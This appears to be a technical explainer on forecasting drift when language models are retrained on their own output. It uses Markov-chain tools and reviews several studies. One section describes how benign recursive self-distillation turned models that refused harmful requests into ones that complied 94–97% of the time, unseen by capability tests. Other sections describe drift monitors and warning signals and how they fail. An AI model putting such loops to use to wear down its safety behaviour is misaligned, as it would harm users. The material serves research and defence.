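For each region, the forecaster finds the set of moves with the lowest total resistance that gives every other region a route to it. These moves form a tree with that region as its root. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) explains that the root of the tree with the lowest total resistance is the stochastically stable state. The lowest-resistance tree for A uses the moves from B to A and from C to A, for a total of 1 + 3 = 4. The lowest totals for B and C are 5 and 6, so A is the stochastically stable state. C is the hardest region to leave, but it is even harder to enter. If each move's probability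 is 0.01 to the power of its resistance, the loop spends about 99% of its time in A, 1% in B and 0.01% in C.

Stochastic stability has two drawbacks as a forecast. The first is that a population can take very long to reach the predicted state. In the ten-agent example, a population that starts at B would need about 500,000 generations to leave it. *Interactive Alignment* suggests that the theory may describe the medium run, but this depends on how common mistakes are. If each agent made a mistake 10% of the time, the wait would fall to about 78 generations.

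The other drawback is that the result holds only as the mistake rate approaches zero. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* shows that if the mistake rate stays fixed, however low, a large enough population can end up in the opposite state from the one the theory predicts. A developer with a real loop should therefore calculate the stationary distribution from the loop's actual population size and estimated mistake rate.

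### When small effects stay small

Small effects stay small if something counteracts the drift strongly enough. Suppose the filter still gives answers without a caveat a 0.5% advantage, but a share h of each generation's training data comes from people, who leave out the caveat half the time. In the long run, the share of answers without a caveat settles where the filter raises it as much as the human data lowers it. The table ignores sampling noise.

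| Human-data share (h) | Long-run share without a caveat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 62% |
| 10% | 51% |

With 10% human data, it no longer matters much that the developer couldn't detect the filter's advantage. Small per-generation errors also matter little in a Markov chain with a large spectral gap. If the gap is 0.5, they accumulate to only twice what one generation adds, compared with 40 times in the two-state example.

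Human data also protect against random loss, but there the number of human samples matters more than their share. Gilestro adds m real samples to every n samples from the previous model and finds that, when m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at

2m/(2m + 1)

of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, whether the model generates a thousand samples or a million. A larger n weakens the pull of the real samples, but it also reduces the random error by the same factor, so n cancels out. A systematic bias doesn't shrink as n grows. A developer who adds ten human samples to a million generated ones could therefore preserve most of the diversity and still have almost no protection against the filter.

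Preserving overall diversity doesn't guarantee that any particular rare item survives. An item with frequency x appears in a batch of 1/x real samples only 63% of the time. Gilestro estimates that a developer needs about 10,000 real samples in every generation to keep supplying something that occurs once in 10,000 samples.

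## What happened when language models were retrained on their own output

Experiments with real language models can test these forecasts because researchers measured later generations as well as early ones. Measurements of the first generation sometimes showed which way a model would drift, but they were much less reliable for predicting how far. In one safety experiment, the first measurements suggested the wrong direction of drift.

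### Safe answers that produced an unsafe model

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studied a loop in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra text, such as feedback. The student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing that text, then becomes the teacher for the next round.

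The researchers used two open models with 14 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and trained them on 20 harmful requests. At first, both models refused every request or steered the answer toward something safe. The extra text was a short cue that did not ask for anything harmful. After training, the researchers tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe questions. When the student learned from answers that the teacher wrote, Phi-4's compliance rose from 26% to 94% and Qwen3's from 31% to 97%. Compliance rose less, to between 47% and 73%, when the student learned from its own answers.

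In the control condition, where the cue told the model not to help, compliance fell or stayed near its starting level. The models that had become unsafe scored no lower than before on school mathematics and following instructions, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change.

The obvious way to forecast this loop is to test the original model, because it is the first teacher and the student learns to imitate it. Adding the cue to the original model's prompt either left its rate of compliance with harmful requests about the same or lowered it. Its answers to the training requests were also safe. These results suggest that training would leave the model as safe as before.

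That forecast holds if the teacher never changes. Compliance did not rise when Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the original model as the teacher throughout, and it fell slightly when they trained repeatedly on the original teacher's 20 answers. The harm appeared only when each updated student became the next teacher.

As a made-up example, suppose the odds that a model complies with a harmful request are 1 to 400, and the cue multiplies the teacher's odds by 1.35.

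| Round | Compliance, original teacher throughout | Compliance, each student becomes the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 95% |

With a fixed teacher, the student reaches the teacher's 0.3% and stops there, but if the teacher changes each round, every round multiplies the odds again. Linear extrapolation from the first round would predict only about 3% at round 30.

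The real experiment is harder to explain, because the cue did not raise Qwen3's compliance at the start, yet compliance reached 97%. It would not have risen that far if the cue had had the same effect in every round, so the cue's effect probably changed as the model changed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the updated model's token probabilities moved steadily away from the original model's, with most of the difference in the first few tokens of each answer. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects those tokens, which often determine whether an answer becomes a refusal. As an initial explanation, the team hypothesizes that the cue slightly shifts the opening tokens and the loop amplifies the shift. If this is right, the opening probabilities are a hidden state that a count of refusals does not measure.

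A round in this experiment is also much smaller than a generation in most retraining loops, because it is a single training update on one answer. The 94% and 97% models had gone through the 20 requests four and six times, or 80 and 120 updates respectively. On average, compliance rose by less than one percentage point per update. With 440 questions, the standard error of a measured compliance rate is about two points, so testing the model after one update could not have revealed the trend.

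The effect did not depend on a fixed cue. When a simulated user who accepted refusals provided the feedback, Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 64%. The mix of training requests mattered more. When the student learned from the teacher's answers to 5 harmful and 15 harmless requests, compliance reached 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4. When Qwen3 learned from its own answers to the same mix, its compliance fell to 14%.

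Larger models became unsafe more readily. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger the model, the more its compliance rose. The smallest model became less compliant, while the largest gained 64 percentage points. Small models started out more compliant, so they had less room to rise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, which gives the loop more to amplify. A developer who tried the loop on the smallest model to save money would have predicted the wrong direction for all the large models.

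### A harmful stage before the end state

If this training continues long enough, the models stop producing usable answers and may, for example, just repeat the feedback. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded every saved model with more than 5% broken answers. From the rest, they chose the one with the highest harmfulness scores on a separate set of questions. The 94% and 97% therefore apply to the worst usable stage of the loop, not its end.

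A model that writes only gibberish can't give anyone instructions for a weapon. The most dangerous period therefore comes earlier, and a forecast of the end state alone would omit it.

Suppose, using made-up rates, that in each generation 5% of refusing models become compliant and 2% of compliant models break down, and that broken models stay broken.

| Generation | Refusing | Complying | Broken |
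|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 30 | 21% | 55% | 23% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 78% |
| Long run | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The share of compliant models peaks at about 55% around generation 30 but is zero in the stationary distribution. A typical compliant phase lasts 50 generations. A developer with the transition table can find the peak by calculating the shares for every generation instead of only the long-run shares.

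### Political lean can grow, shrink or change sides

In an older experiment, *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tracked GPT-2's political lean over ten generations. They first trained it on 1,518 American news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They trained each later generation on articles its predecessor had generated, and used a classifier to label the articles' political lean.

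The classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before it was trained on the balanced human articles, and 53.7% afterwards. The share peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off. Because the models generated text deterministically, the theory of maximising learners would roughly predict this exaggerated preference. The first trained model already leaned further right than its data, which indicated the direction of the drift but not where it would stop.

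Keeping some human data reversed the trend. The right-leaning share at generation 10 was 42% when 10% of the human articles stayed in every round's training data, and 43% when all earlier data stayed. Each of these loops starts by training on the same human articles, so testing the first model could not have shown which of them would drift right. Taori and Hashimoto's cap doesn't help either, because dividing the first model's excess of 20 percentage points by a human-data share of 10% gives a cap of about 200 points, and a share can't change by more than 100.

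Wang and colleagues also started a loop from centrist articles only. The share of centrist output rose from 73% to 88% by generation 10, and keeping a tenth of the real articles did not prevent the rise. The output was becoming more like the human articles, which were all centrist in this loop, but Wang and colleagues count the rise as bias amplification.

The late measurements should be interpreted with some caution, because much of the text was incoherent by generation 10. The classifier was trained on articles written by people, so its labels may mean little for such text. Perplexity kept improving while the articles became repetitive, so it did not reflect the decline.

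In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), Kovač, Perez and colleagues found that the direction of political drift can depend on the human data. They trained small models on tweets by US senators and varied the proportion of left-wing tweets. Over 20 generations, a strong lean to either side weakened. A moderate left-wing lean strengthened, and a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one.

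A single fixed point slightly to the left of neutral could produce all of these effects. In this made-up example, negative numbers are left-wing, the fixed point is −8, and the loop closes half the distance to it.

| Lean of the human data | Lean at the end | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | −24 | Bias shrinks |
| −4 | −6 | Bias grows |
| +4 | −2 | Bias changes sides |
| +40 | +16 | Bias shrinks |

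A developer who tested only the second dataset might conclude that the loop amplifies bias, which would be wrong for the other three. Testing several datasets would reveal the fixed point. Its position also depends on which model scores the tweets. Kovač and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, and a different model might score different tweets as neutral.

### Predicting drift from the human data

Kovač and colleagues also looked for properties of the human data associated with larger losses of quality and diversity. They made 800 clusters of texts from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia and ran two chains on each. Model output made up an eighth of the new text in one chain and a quarter in the other. In every generation, they fine-tuned a new base model on 4,000 texts from a growing pool.

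For each of the 1,600 chains, the study divided the final quality and diversity by their values at generation 0, then used regression to relate these ratios to six properties of the human texts. This tests whether a developer can identify risky data before the loop begins. Because generation 0 serves only as a baseline, the study does not test whether an early change predicts a later one.

Varied wording was the trait most consistently associated with larger losses, in 11 of 18 regressions covering the two outcomes for different datasets and shares of model output. Longer text also generally had larger losses, while higher-quality text generally had smaller ones. Texts that varied more in meaning tended to have smaller losses, so diversity of wording and diversity of meaning had opposite associations with loss. These are correlations across clusters. To use them for a numerical forecast,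 a developer would have to check the predictions on clusters left out of the regression.

When a model trained on all three kinds of text together, each kind drifted largely independently of the others. Only 3 of 21 significant effects linked the properties of one kind of text to losses in another. A single average across all three could therefore hide a decline in Reddit posts if Wikipedia paragraphs stayed stable.

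Losses did not always grow steadily with the share of model output either. For tweets, they grew until the share reached about half, then levelled off. For Wikipedia text, the largest drops came at intermediate shares, so a forecaster who interpolated between a low share and a high one would have missed them. Kovač and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simple simulation in which models learned more readily from text that matched their existing preferences.

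### When the first step misleads about direction and distance

In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) asked whether a model that writes much of the world's training text would make other models write more like it. They retrained eight open models with one to three billion parameters on a shared pool of the models' own texts, starting every generation from the original base weights. Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote an equal share of the pool (12.5%) in some runs and up to 90% in others.

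The table shows the average distance between Phi-2's texts and those of the other seven models, measured with a text encoder. Lower numbers mean more similar texts. Each cell gives the results of two runs.

| Phi-2's share of the pool | At the start | Generation 1 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 13.5, 12.1 | 3.3, 4.2 | 7.0, 8.2 |
| 50% | 13.5, 12.1 | 6.2, 6.5 | 12.0, 22.4 |
| 90% | 13.5, 12.1 | 8.5, 10.2 | 23.3, 13.6 |

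After one generation, the other models had moved closer to Phi-2 in every run. By generation 5, they were farther from Phi-2 than at the start in three of the four runs in which it generated at least half the pool. A forecaster with only the first generation's measurements would probably have predicted that the models would converge on Phi-2.

Phi-2 mainly slowed the drift. When it wrote 90% of the pool, the models were less than half a generation behind those in the equal-share runs after one generation, and about two and a half generations behind by generation 5. Phi-2 drifted slowly when it learned mostly from its own text, so it kept filling the pool with text from an early stage of the drift. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half the pool, it kept drifting at its usual pace, and the other models did not slow down. Human text also slowed the drift without changing its direction much.

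All of these models were losing function words, such as "the" and "of". With equal shares, the number per thousand words fell from 211 to 154 in the first generation. It then fell to 115, 95, 83 and 78, and reached 74 by generation 10. The first change was in the right direction, but subtracting the same amount each generation would have taken the number below zero by generation 4.

Estimating the slope from successive changes in a single run works better, but not consistently. The next table shows this method applied to Liu and Han's rounded figures.

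| Last generation measured | Predicted long-run function words per thousand |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 74 |
| 4 | 65 |
| 5 | 74 |

The forecast from generation 3 matched the value at generation 10, but partly by luck, because adding another generation of data made the forecast less accurate. The ratio between successive changes was not constant, even though every model started from the same weights.

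The choice of scale can also make the drift seem to accelerate, because the distance that Liu and Han used grows with the square of the displacement. The models' average distance from their starting point rose by 15 units in the first generation and 20 in the second. On a square-root scale, the first generation accounts for about 40% of the displacement at generation 10, and each of the next six steps is smaller than the one before.

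A sampling setting determined the direction of this drift. The models generated text with penalties for repeating words, and function words repeat most. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, function words rose from 302 to 339 per thousand over four generations, and the texts became repetitive. Temperature can matter as much. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026), a small language model's prediction error grew about 90 times faster per generation at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1. A rate that a developer measures under one setting may therefore be useless under another.

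Drift can also reverse while the settings stay the same. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* followed LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten generations in English, German and Turkish. Compositionality, which is how regularly the meaning of an expression follows from its parts, first rose and then fell. The pattern persisted even when the starting data were already as regular as possible, so the early rise was not just the loss of noise. A developer who stopped after the first generation would have expected compositionality to keep rising.

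### Separating the effect of the data from the effect of training

A measured change can also come from the training itself. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, tested for this with two Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. After a first round of training on human answers to 5,000 biomedical questions, one loop trained each model on the previous model's answers, while a control loop kept using the human answers. In both loops, each generation started from the previous generation's trained weights. The table gives the average change from generation 0 to generation 3 over two runs.

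| Measure | 0.5B, own answers | 0.5B, human answers | 3B, own answers | 3B, human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference answer on diseases (0 to 1) | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| Share of named diseases and chemicals found in the source text | −0.16 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| Answer length in words | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.2 | −4.6 |
| Perplexity | +9.8 | +11.9 | +7.7 | +3.2 |

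Training on model output had a clear effect in the first two rows. But the smaller model's perplexity rose even more with training on human answers, and most of that model's increase in answer length also appeared in the control.

Generation 0 can't provide this comparison, because both loops train on human answers there. The developer needs at least one generation of each kind of training. Even then, the total change from generation 0 to generation 3 doesn't show whether the decline was slowing. The measures are also indirect, since mentioning a disease that isn't in the source text isn't necessarily a medical error.

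Bhandari and Lingthep found no increase in repeated three-word sequences, but the settings they used to produce text prohibited such repeats and would have hidden a tendency to repeat in any generation of the model.

Most of the effects were larger in the 3-billion-parameter model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but together with the self-distillation results, they suggest that forecasting from small pilot models may be risky. Models of similar size can also differ. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han retrained eight models with a separate random seed for each request. Five drifted slowly, while the other three lost coherence within three generations.

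### Why a rule measured in the first generation can expire

In a retraining loop, training can change the transition matrix from one generation to the next. If s is the starting distribution, written as a row, the distribution after n generations is

s P₁ P₂ … Pₙ,

where P₁ is the matrix for the first generation, P₂ for the second, and so on. One generation of measurements can reveal P₁ completely and still say little about P₂₀.

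The two-state example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a loop loses its caveat with probability 0.02 per generation and regains it with probability 0.08. The developer measures both probabilities perfectly in the first generation, but each round of training reduces the probability of regaining it by a tenth.

| Generation | Without a caveat if the rule stays the same | Without a caveat if recovery weakens |
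|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 13% | 15% |
| 20 | 18% | 28% |
| 50 | 20% | 58% |
| Long run | 20% | 100% |

Starting runs in every state and using a larger sample do not prevent this error. The two forecasts are still close at generation 10, so the developer could have ten generations of data and still be confident in the wrong one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues came close to testing this problem directly. They calculated a score that estimates how far a single training update on a prompt would push the model toward unsafe answers. By recalculating the score as training went on, they could identify harmless-looking prompts that made the models less safe.

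They then tried using the score as a safeguard, but calculated it only once, with the original model. They selected the 20 harmless prompts with the lowest scores and trained on them for 200 updates. Qwen3's compliance with harmful requests fell from 31% to 28% or 23%, depending on the training method. Phi-4's rose from 26% to 55% or 47%. The prompts that looked safest for the original Phi-4 were not safe once training had changed it. The score is an approximation, so small errors that built up over 200 updates may also have contributed.

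*Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* shows a changing rule in a much simpler model, a Markov chain. Each generation estimates a new transition matrix from a sequence that the previous matrix generated. Over 5,000 generations, the eigenvalues below the largest one rose toward 1 and the spectral gap narrowed, probably because rare transitions, like rare words, can disappear by chance from a finite sample, leaving the chain fewer ways to move between groups of states. A half-life calculated from the first matrix would therefore be too short for the later ones.

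Restarting each generation from the same base weights removes one source of change, but the rule for how a summary score moves from one generation to the next can still change. The pace of function-word loss, for example, did not stay constant. When each model instead inherits the previous model's weights, a developer has to measure the rule again in later models to know whether it still applies.

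## Testing a long-run forecast before relying on it

Remeasuring the rule at every generation would take as much work as running the loop. Fewer runs, each lasting a few generations, can show whether a forecast is wrong before anyone relies on it.

### The Chapman-Kolmogorov test

If one transition matrix P governs every generation, multiplying P by itself k times gives the probabilities for k generations. The developer can run some loops for k generations, count where they end up, and compare:

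Pᵏ ≈ M(k),

where M(k) is the table counted from the longer runs. This is the Chapman-Kolmogorov test. The generation-2 check in the three-state safety example was its simplest form.

In a made-up fixed-model chain that rephrases answers, an answer with a caveat loses it with probability 0.02 per generation. The answer then reads as if something were missing, so in each following generation the model may restore the caveat (probability 0.3) or smooth over the gap (0.3), and otherwise the gap remains (0.4). Once the gap is smoothed over, the caveat returns with a probability of only 0.002 per generation.

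The developer tracks only whether an answer has a caveat, and makes the starting texts without one by deleting the caveat. These texts all have fresh gaps, so the measured probability that the caveat returns is 0.3, and the forecast for the long-run share of answers without a caveat is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.3), or about 6%. The table shows what happens to answers that start with a caveat.

| Generation | Forecast share without a caveat | Actual share |
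|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 6% | 11% |
| 50 | 6% | 38% |
| Long run | 6% | 83% |

The forecast for generation 2 is exactly right because any caveat missing at generation 1 has only just disappeared, as in the developer's edited texts. The developer would need about 2,100 runs to detect the forecast's error at generation 5, but about 170 at generation 10.

Prinz, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Markov models of molecular kinetics*, warn against comparing only one step with two, because small early errors can grow. They recommend testing every length for which there are data. To keep this manageable, they track the probability of being in a few important groups of states instead of checking every matrix entry. They also caution that overlapping stretches of the same run are not independent, so treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow.

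### How molecular dynamics chooses a time step

Prinz and colleagues developed their version of the test for simulations of molecules. A protein may take far longer to change shape than a computer can simulate in one run, so researchers run many short simulations, sort the shapes into states, and count the transitions between them. The result is a Markov state model, whose time step is called the lag time.

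A short lag time often makes the model wrong, because the molecule still "remembers" where it was within a state. To choose a longer one, researchers estimate the matrix at several lag times and calculate the implied timescale from each:

t = −τ / ln λ,

where τ is the lag time and λ is the second eigenvalue. If the model is right, t is the same at every lag time. In the original two-state example, λ is 0.975 for a lag of one generation, so t is 39.5 generations. Multiplying this by ln 2 gives the half-life of 27. Researchers usually pick a lag time at which t has levelled off, then run the Chapman-Kolmogorov test on that model.

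The second step is needed because, as Prinz and colleagues point out, a constant timescale doesn't prove that the process is a Markov chain. *Markov State Models Reveal a Two-Step Mechanism of miRNA Loading* gives an example from a human protein. A model with 480 states passed both checks at a lag time of 20 nanoseconds. When the researchers merged the 480 states into seven, the timescales still looked right, but the seven-state model predicted faster changes than the simulations showed.

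Dividing a system into finer states can remove the need for a long lag time. Prinz and colleagues simulated a particle that moves at random between two wells. With one state for each well, the forecast was poor at a lag of 100 steps, good at 500 and excellent at 2,000. With six states, most of them near the barrier between the wells, the forecast stayed within the error bars even at a lag of 100 steps.

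The same calculation for the caveat example shows the effect of using states that are too coarse. For each row, the developer starts from answers with a caveat and from freshly edited answers without one, and uses only the outcome after the given number of generations.

| Lag time in generations | Implied timescale | Forecast long-run share without a caveat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 6% |
| 10 | 12 | 19% |
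| 50 | 38 | 52% |
| True values | 84 | 83% |

The timescale keeps rising, a sign that none of these lag times is long enough. By generation 50, the developer would have run the whole period of interest anyway. Splitting the caveat-free answers by whether they have a gap would give the right forecast from a single generation.

He, Paul and Roux (2021) explain in *A critical perspective on Markov state model treatments of protein–protein association* that finer states and longer lag times both require more data. They had plentiful data from simulations of two proteins that bind and separate. Their main model's binding constant, which depends on the long-run ratio of bound to unbound pairs, was within 1% of the value counted directly, but its rates of binding and separation were 13% and 9% too low.

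That agreement would be harder to achieve from one generation of measurements. When a matrix comes from one long run, the run enters each state about as often as it leaves, so the matrix's stationary distribution nearly matches the frequencies in that run, even if the states are poorly chosen. Prinz and colleagues therefore find that their test is uninformative at times much longer than the relaxation time. A one-generation forecast need not match the long-run frequencies, and in the caveat example its error is largest in the long run.

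### Starting from distant states

Testing the caveat forecast from the other starting state, edited answers, would have exposed the error sooner. From that state, the matrix predicts that 50% of answers will have a caveat after two generations, but the true figure is 41%. A test with about 120 runs could detect that difference.

The matrix predicts that by generation 10, the share of answers without a caveat should differ by only about 2 percentage points between the two groups, even though they started in different states. The actual difference is 43 points. If such a difference stops shrinking, the loop may have more than one end state.

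Geng and colleagues prove that the relative entropy between two distributions never increases when both pass through the same transition matrix. This holds even if the matrix changes from one generation to the next, provided both groups pass through the same matrices. If the relative entropy between the groups grows by more than sampling error can explain, something outside the tracked state must be affecting them, which rules out the model entirely.

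The starting texts within each state matter too. In *Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations*, Nüske, Wu and colleagues (2017) calculated the effect of starting 90% of short simulations in one of two wells. At short lag times, the estimated long-run share of each well was badly biased. The bias disappeared only when the lag time approached the system's slowest relaxation time, although dividing the same wells into five states reduced it at much shorter lag times.

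One-step runs give unbiased transition probabilities if the starting points within each state have the same mix as in the long run. In the caveat example, that means fewer than 1% of the answers without caveats would have a fresh gap. A developer who started with that mix would measure a return probability of 0.004 and correctly forecast 83%, but would need to know the long run to choose it.

Discarding the beginning of each run, which Nüske and colleagues list among earlier proposals, partly solves the problem. If the developer lets the edited answers run for ten generations before measuring how often caveats return, the forecast rises from 6% to 65%. This is still too low, but much closer than the 19% from using a lag time of ten generations.

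### Finding out why a forecast failed

In a fixed-model chain with constant settings, a failed test suggests that the states are too coarse. In a retraining loop, the rule may have changed. The developer can check this by giving a later model the same starting datasets used in the first measurement. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the rule has changed.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a more formal check for hidden memory in records of AI agents at work. It fits one model in which the next state depends only on the present state and another in which it also depends on the previous one. It then compares them using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters. In the caveat example, an answer regains its caveat with probability 0.30 one generation after losing it, but 0.17 if it has already spent two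 generations without one, so with enough runs the second model would score better.

Coarse states can still be good enough for a particular purpose. *MarkovScale* (2026) reduces a language model's repeated revisions of an answer to two states, correct and wrong. It assumes only that the rates of switching between them are stable enough to predict later accuracy, not that the model's reasoning has no memory. A developer can test this narrower assumption directly, but passing the test would not validate forecasts of anything else about the answers.

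### Comparison with a simple baseline

A forecast can pass these checks and still be no more accurate than the simplest baseline, which is to assume that nothing will change after the last measurement. For a slow loop, this baseline is hard to beat over a few generations, so the comparison should cover as much as possible of the period for which the developer needs the forecast. Perez and colleagues' ten-to-fifty-generation check had no such baseline, which is one reason it is hard to say how well their method did.

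The developer should also hold back later generations for testing, rather than a random selection of runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* fitted its chains to half of the runs from seven controlled agent systems and tested them on the other half. The predicted probability of success by any given step was always within 5.3 percentage points of the observed one. This is good evidence that the results carry over to new runs of the same kind. But both halves covered the same steps, so the test could not have detected a change in the rule after those steps. The paper leaves real benchmark runs to future work.

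Geng and colleagues ran the most direct test so far on a language model. They had GPT-4o mini rephrase 150 sentences from each of three collections, 500 times each. For each resulting chain, they estimated a transition matrix from the first half and compared its forecast with the second half.

One of the two comparisons used return times. If a chain spends a share π of its time on a sentence, the average gap between visits to that sentence is 1/π steps, so a sentence with a 20% share should recur every five steps on average. The other comparison used total variation, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The baseline reused each sentence's frequency in the first half.

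| Source of sentences | Correlation between predicted and observed return times | Forecast error (total variation) | Baseline error (total variation) | Chains with new sentences in the last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Book summaries | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 66% |
| News | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 76% |

The forecasts identified which sentences would return soon and which would take longer, but they predicted frequencies less accurately than the baseline did. The matrix may contribute little even to the correlations, since a sentence common in the first half is likely to recur sooner in the second. Geng and colleagues don't report how well the baseline predicted return times.

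The baseline's advantage probably comes from how Geng and colleagues smoothed the matrices, adding half a transition to every cell. With ten or eleven common sentences and one state for everything else, this added five or six invented transitions to each row, and some rows may have had only about five real ones. Without smoothing, each matrix's stationary distribution would have nearly matched the frequencies in the first half, because each matrix came from a single run.

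The chains were also still changing. On average, they had produced between 24 and 31 different sentences after 50 steps and between 104 and 163 after 500. Only 5% to 11% of chains produced three or fewer different sentences in their last 50 steps. Yet the fitted matrices had spectral gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, which imply that the influence of the starting sentence halves every one or two steps. Geng and colleagues call these gaps narrow and conclude that the chains had not settled. The mismatch more likely arose because the matrices grouped all uncommon sentences into a single state, so they could not show a slow movement from one set of wordings to another.

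These results give reason to distrust stationary distributions calculated from coarse states, but they don't show that forecasting from one generation is hopeless. Geng and colleagues estimated each matrix from about 250 consecutive steps of one chain, not from runs started in every state. They tracked exact sentences, so replacing a single word counted as a move to a new state. A broader property, such as whether a caveat is present, might stabilize even while the wording keeps changing. They also excluded 32 of the 450 chains because fewer than three sentences recurred often enough in the first half. And because the model never changed, the experiment doesn't show how well a forecast would hold up in a retraining loop.

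### Monitoring the loop as it runs

A developer who has checked a forecast still needs to know whether the loop later departs from it. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring drift against the first model instead of the previous one. If a drift score rose by 0.02 every cycle, an alarm set at 0.05 per cycle would never go off, even though the total would reach 0.40 after 20 cycles.

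The Goal Drift Index is a weighted average of changes in meaning (38%), the overall distribution of answers (29%), format (21%) and vocabulary (12%). Its test used Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles each. These cycles revised the prompts without retraining the model.

Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three areas, below the alarm level of 0.44. Answer-quality scores rose by 18% in coding and 17% in mathematics, but by only 4% in truthfulness. These results are weak evidence that the monitoring controlled drift, because there was no unmonitored loop for comparison, and the procedure stopped any task whose index exceeded the alarm level, which alone would tend to keep the averages low. Sahoo and colleagues also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

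The average trend would have been a poor forecast for individual tasks. The index rose by an average of 0.05 per cycle, and at that rate a typical task would pass the alarm level in about two more cycles. But the index was flat or falling in 121 tasks and rising in the other 68. The developer also can't tell from the distance to the first model whether a loop is still moving, so it should track the change in each generation as well. If the first model was already unsafe, a later model that stays close to it may be unsafe too.

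In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang looked for a signal that changes before performance falls. He retrained a small language model on its own stories in five runs and measured the entropy of its predictions on 2,000 fixed prompts. He counted it as a warning when entropy fell below half its starting value or, if entropy alone was ambiguous, when the model's internal representations changed much less between generations. He defined collapse as perplexity on real text rising above five times its best value so far and never recovering. The warning preceded collapse in all five runs, by a median of two generations.

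An early warning is useful because models are harder to repair in later generations. Zhang took models from different generations of one run and trained each briefly on data that included 0.5% real text. The generation-4 model ended with a perplexity of 57 and the generation-8 model with 124. With four times as much training and 10% real text, both recovered to between 36 and 39.

The size of the lead depends on the definitions, since a halving of entropy is a much milder change than a fivefold rise in perplexity. In Zhang's GPT-2 experiment, entropy first fell below half its starting value at generation 4. By then perplexity had risen from its low of 23 to 50, so a developer watching for any sustained rise in perplexity would have noticed the problem at about the same time.

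The same threshold also gave a false alarm. When 10% of the training data was real, GPT-2's entropy fell below half its starting value at generations 2 and 3 and then recovered. At generation 10 its perplexity was 29.7, slightly better than at the start. A threshold that works for one data regime may therefore need recalibration for another.

Zhang also used entropy to adjust the share of model output in each generation's training data. This prevented collapse in the story experiment, with a final perplexity of 11.9. But keeping the share fixed at 27%, the adjustable system's average, gave a slightly better 10.9. Zhang points out that nobody would have known the right fixed share in advance, and expects the adjustable system to do better when conditions change, though the experiment did not test this.

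### What a forecast should state

A forecast is much easier to check if the developer writes down its conditions before seeing later generations. The table lists these conditions for the original two-state caveat example, treated as a fixed-model chain. The probabilities come from the 30,000 runs described earlier, but the check results are made up.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| State definition | Whether the answer has a caveat, as judged by a fixed classifier |
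| Data regime | One unchanged model, prompt and temperature; a new random seed for every call; no human text added |
| Horizon | Generation 50, starting from answers with a caveat |
| Forecast and interval | 57% without a caveat; 95% interval from 52% to 62%, for sampling error only |
| Checks passed | Forecasts for generations 2, 5 and 10 matched new runs from both states and beat the assumption of no change |
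| Finding that would void it | A share outside about 15% to 21% in 1,000 new runs at generation 10, or any change to the model or prompt |

The horizon matters because the long-run share would be 80%. The interval doesn't account for errors from the choice of states, which can be far larger than sampling error. Such an error produced the forecast of 6% instead of 83%.

For a retraining loop, the data regime should also include the share of human data, any filter, whether new data replace the old data or are added to them, and whether each model inherits its predecessor's weights. The finding that would void the forecast should be one the developer can observe well before the horizon. If nothing could contradict the forecast until generation 50, the developer will have relied on it until then with no chance to correct it.
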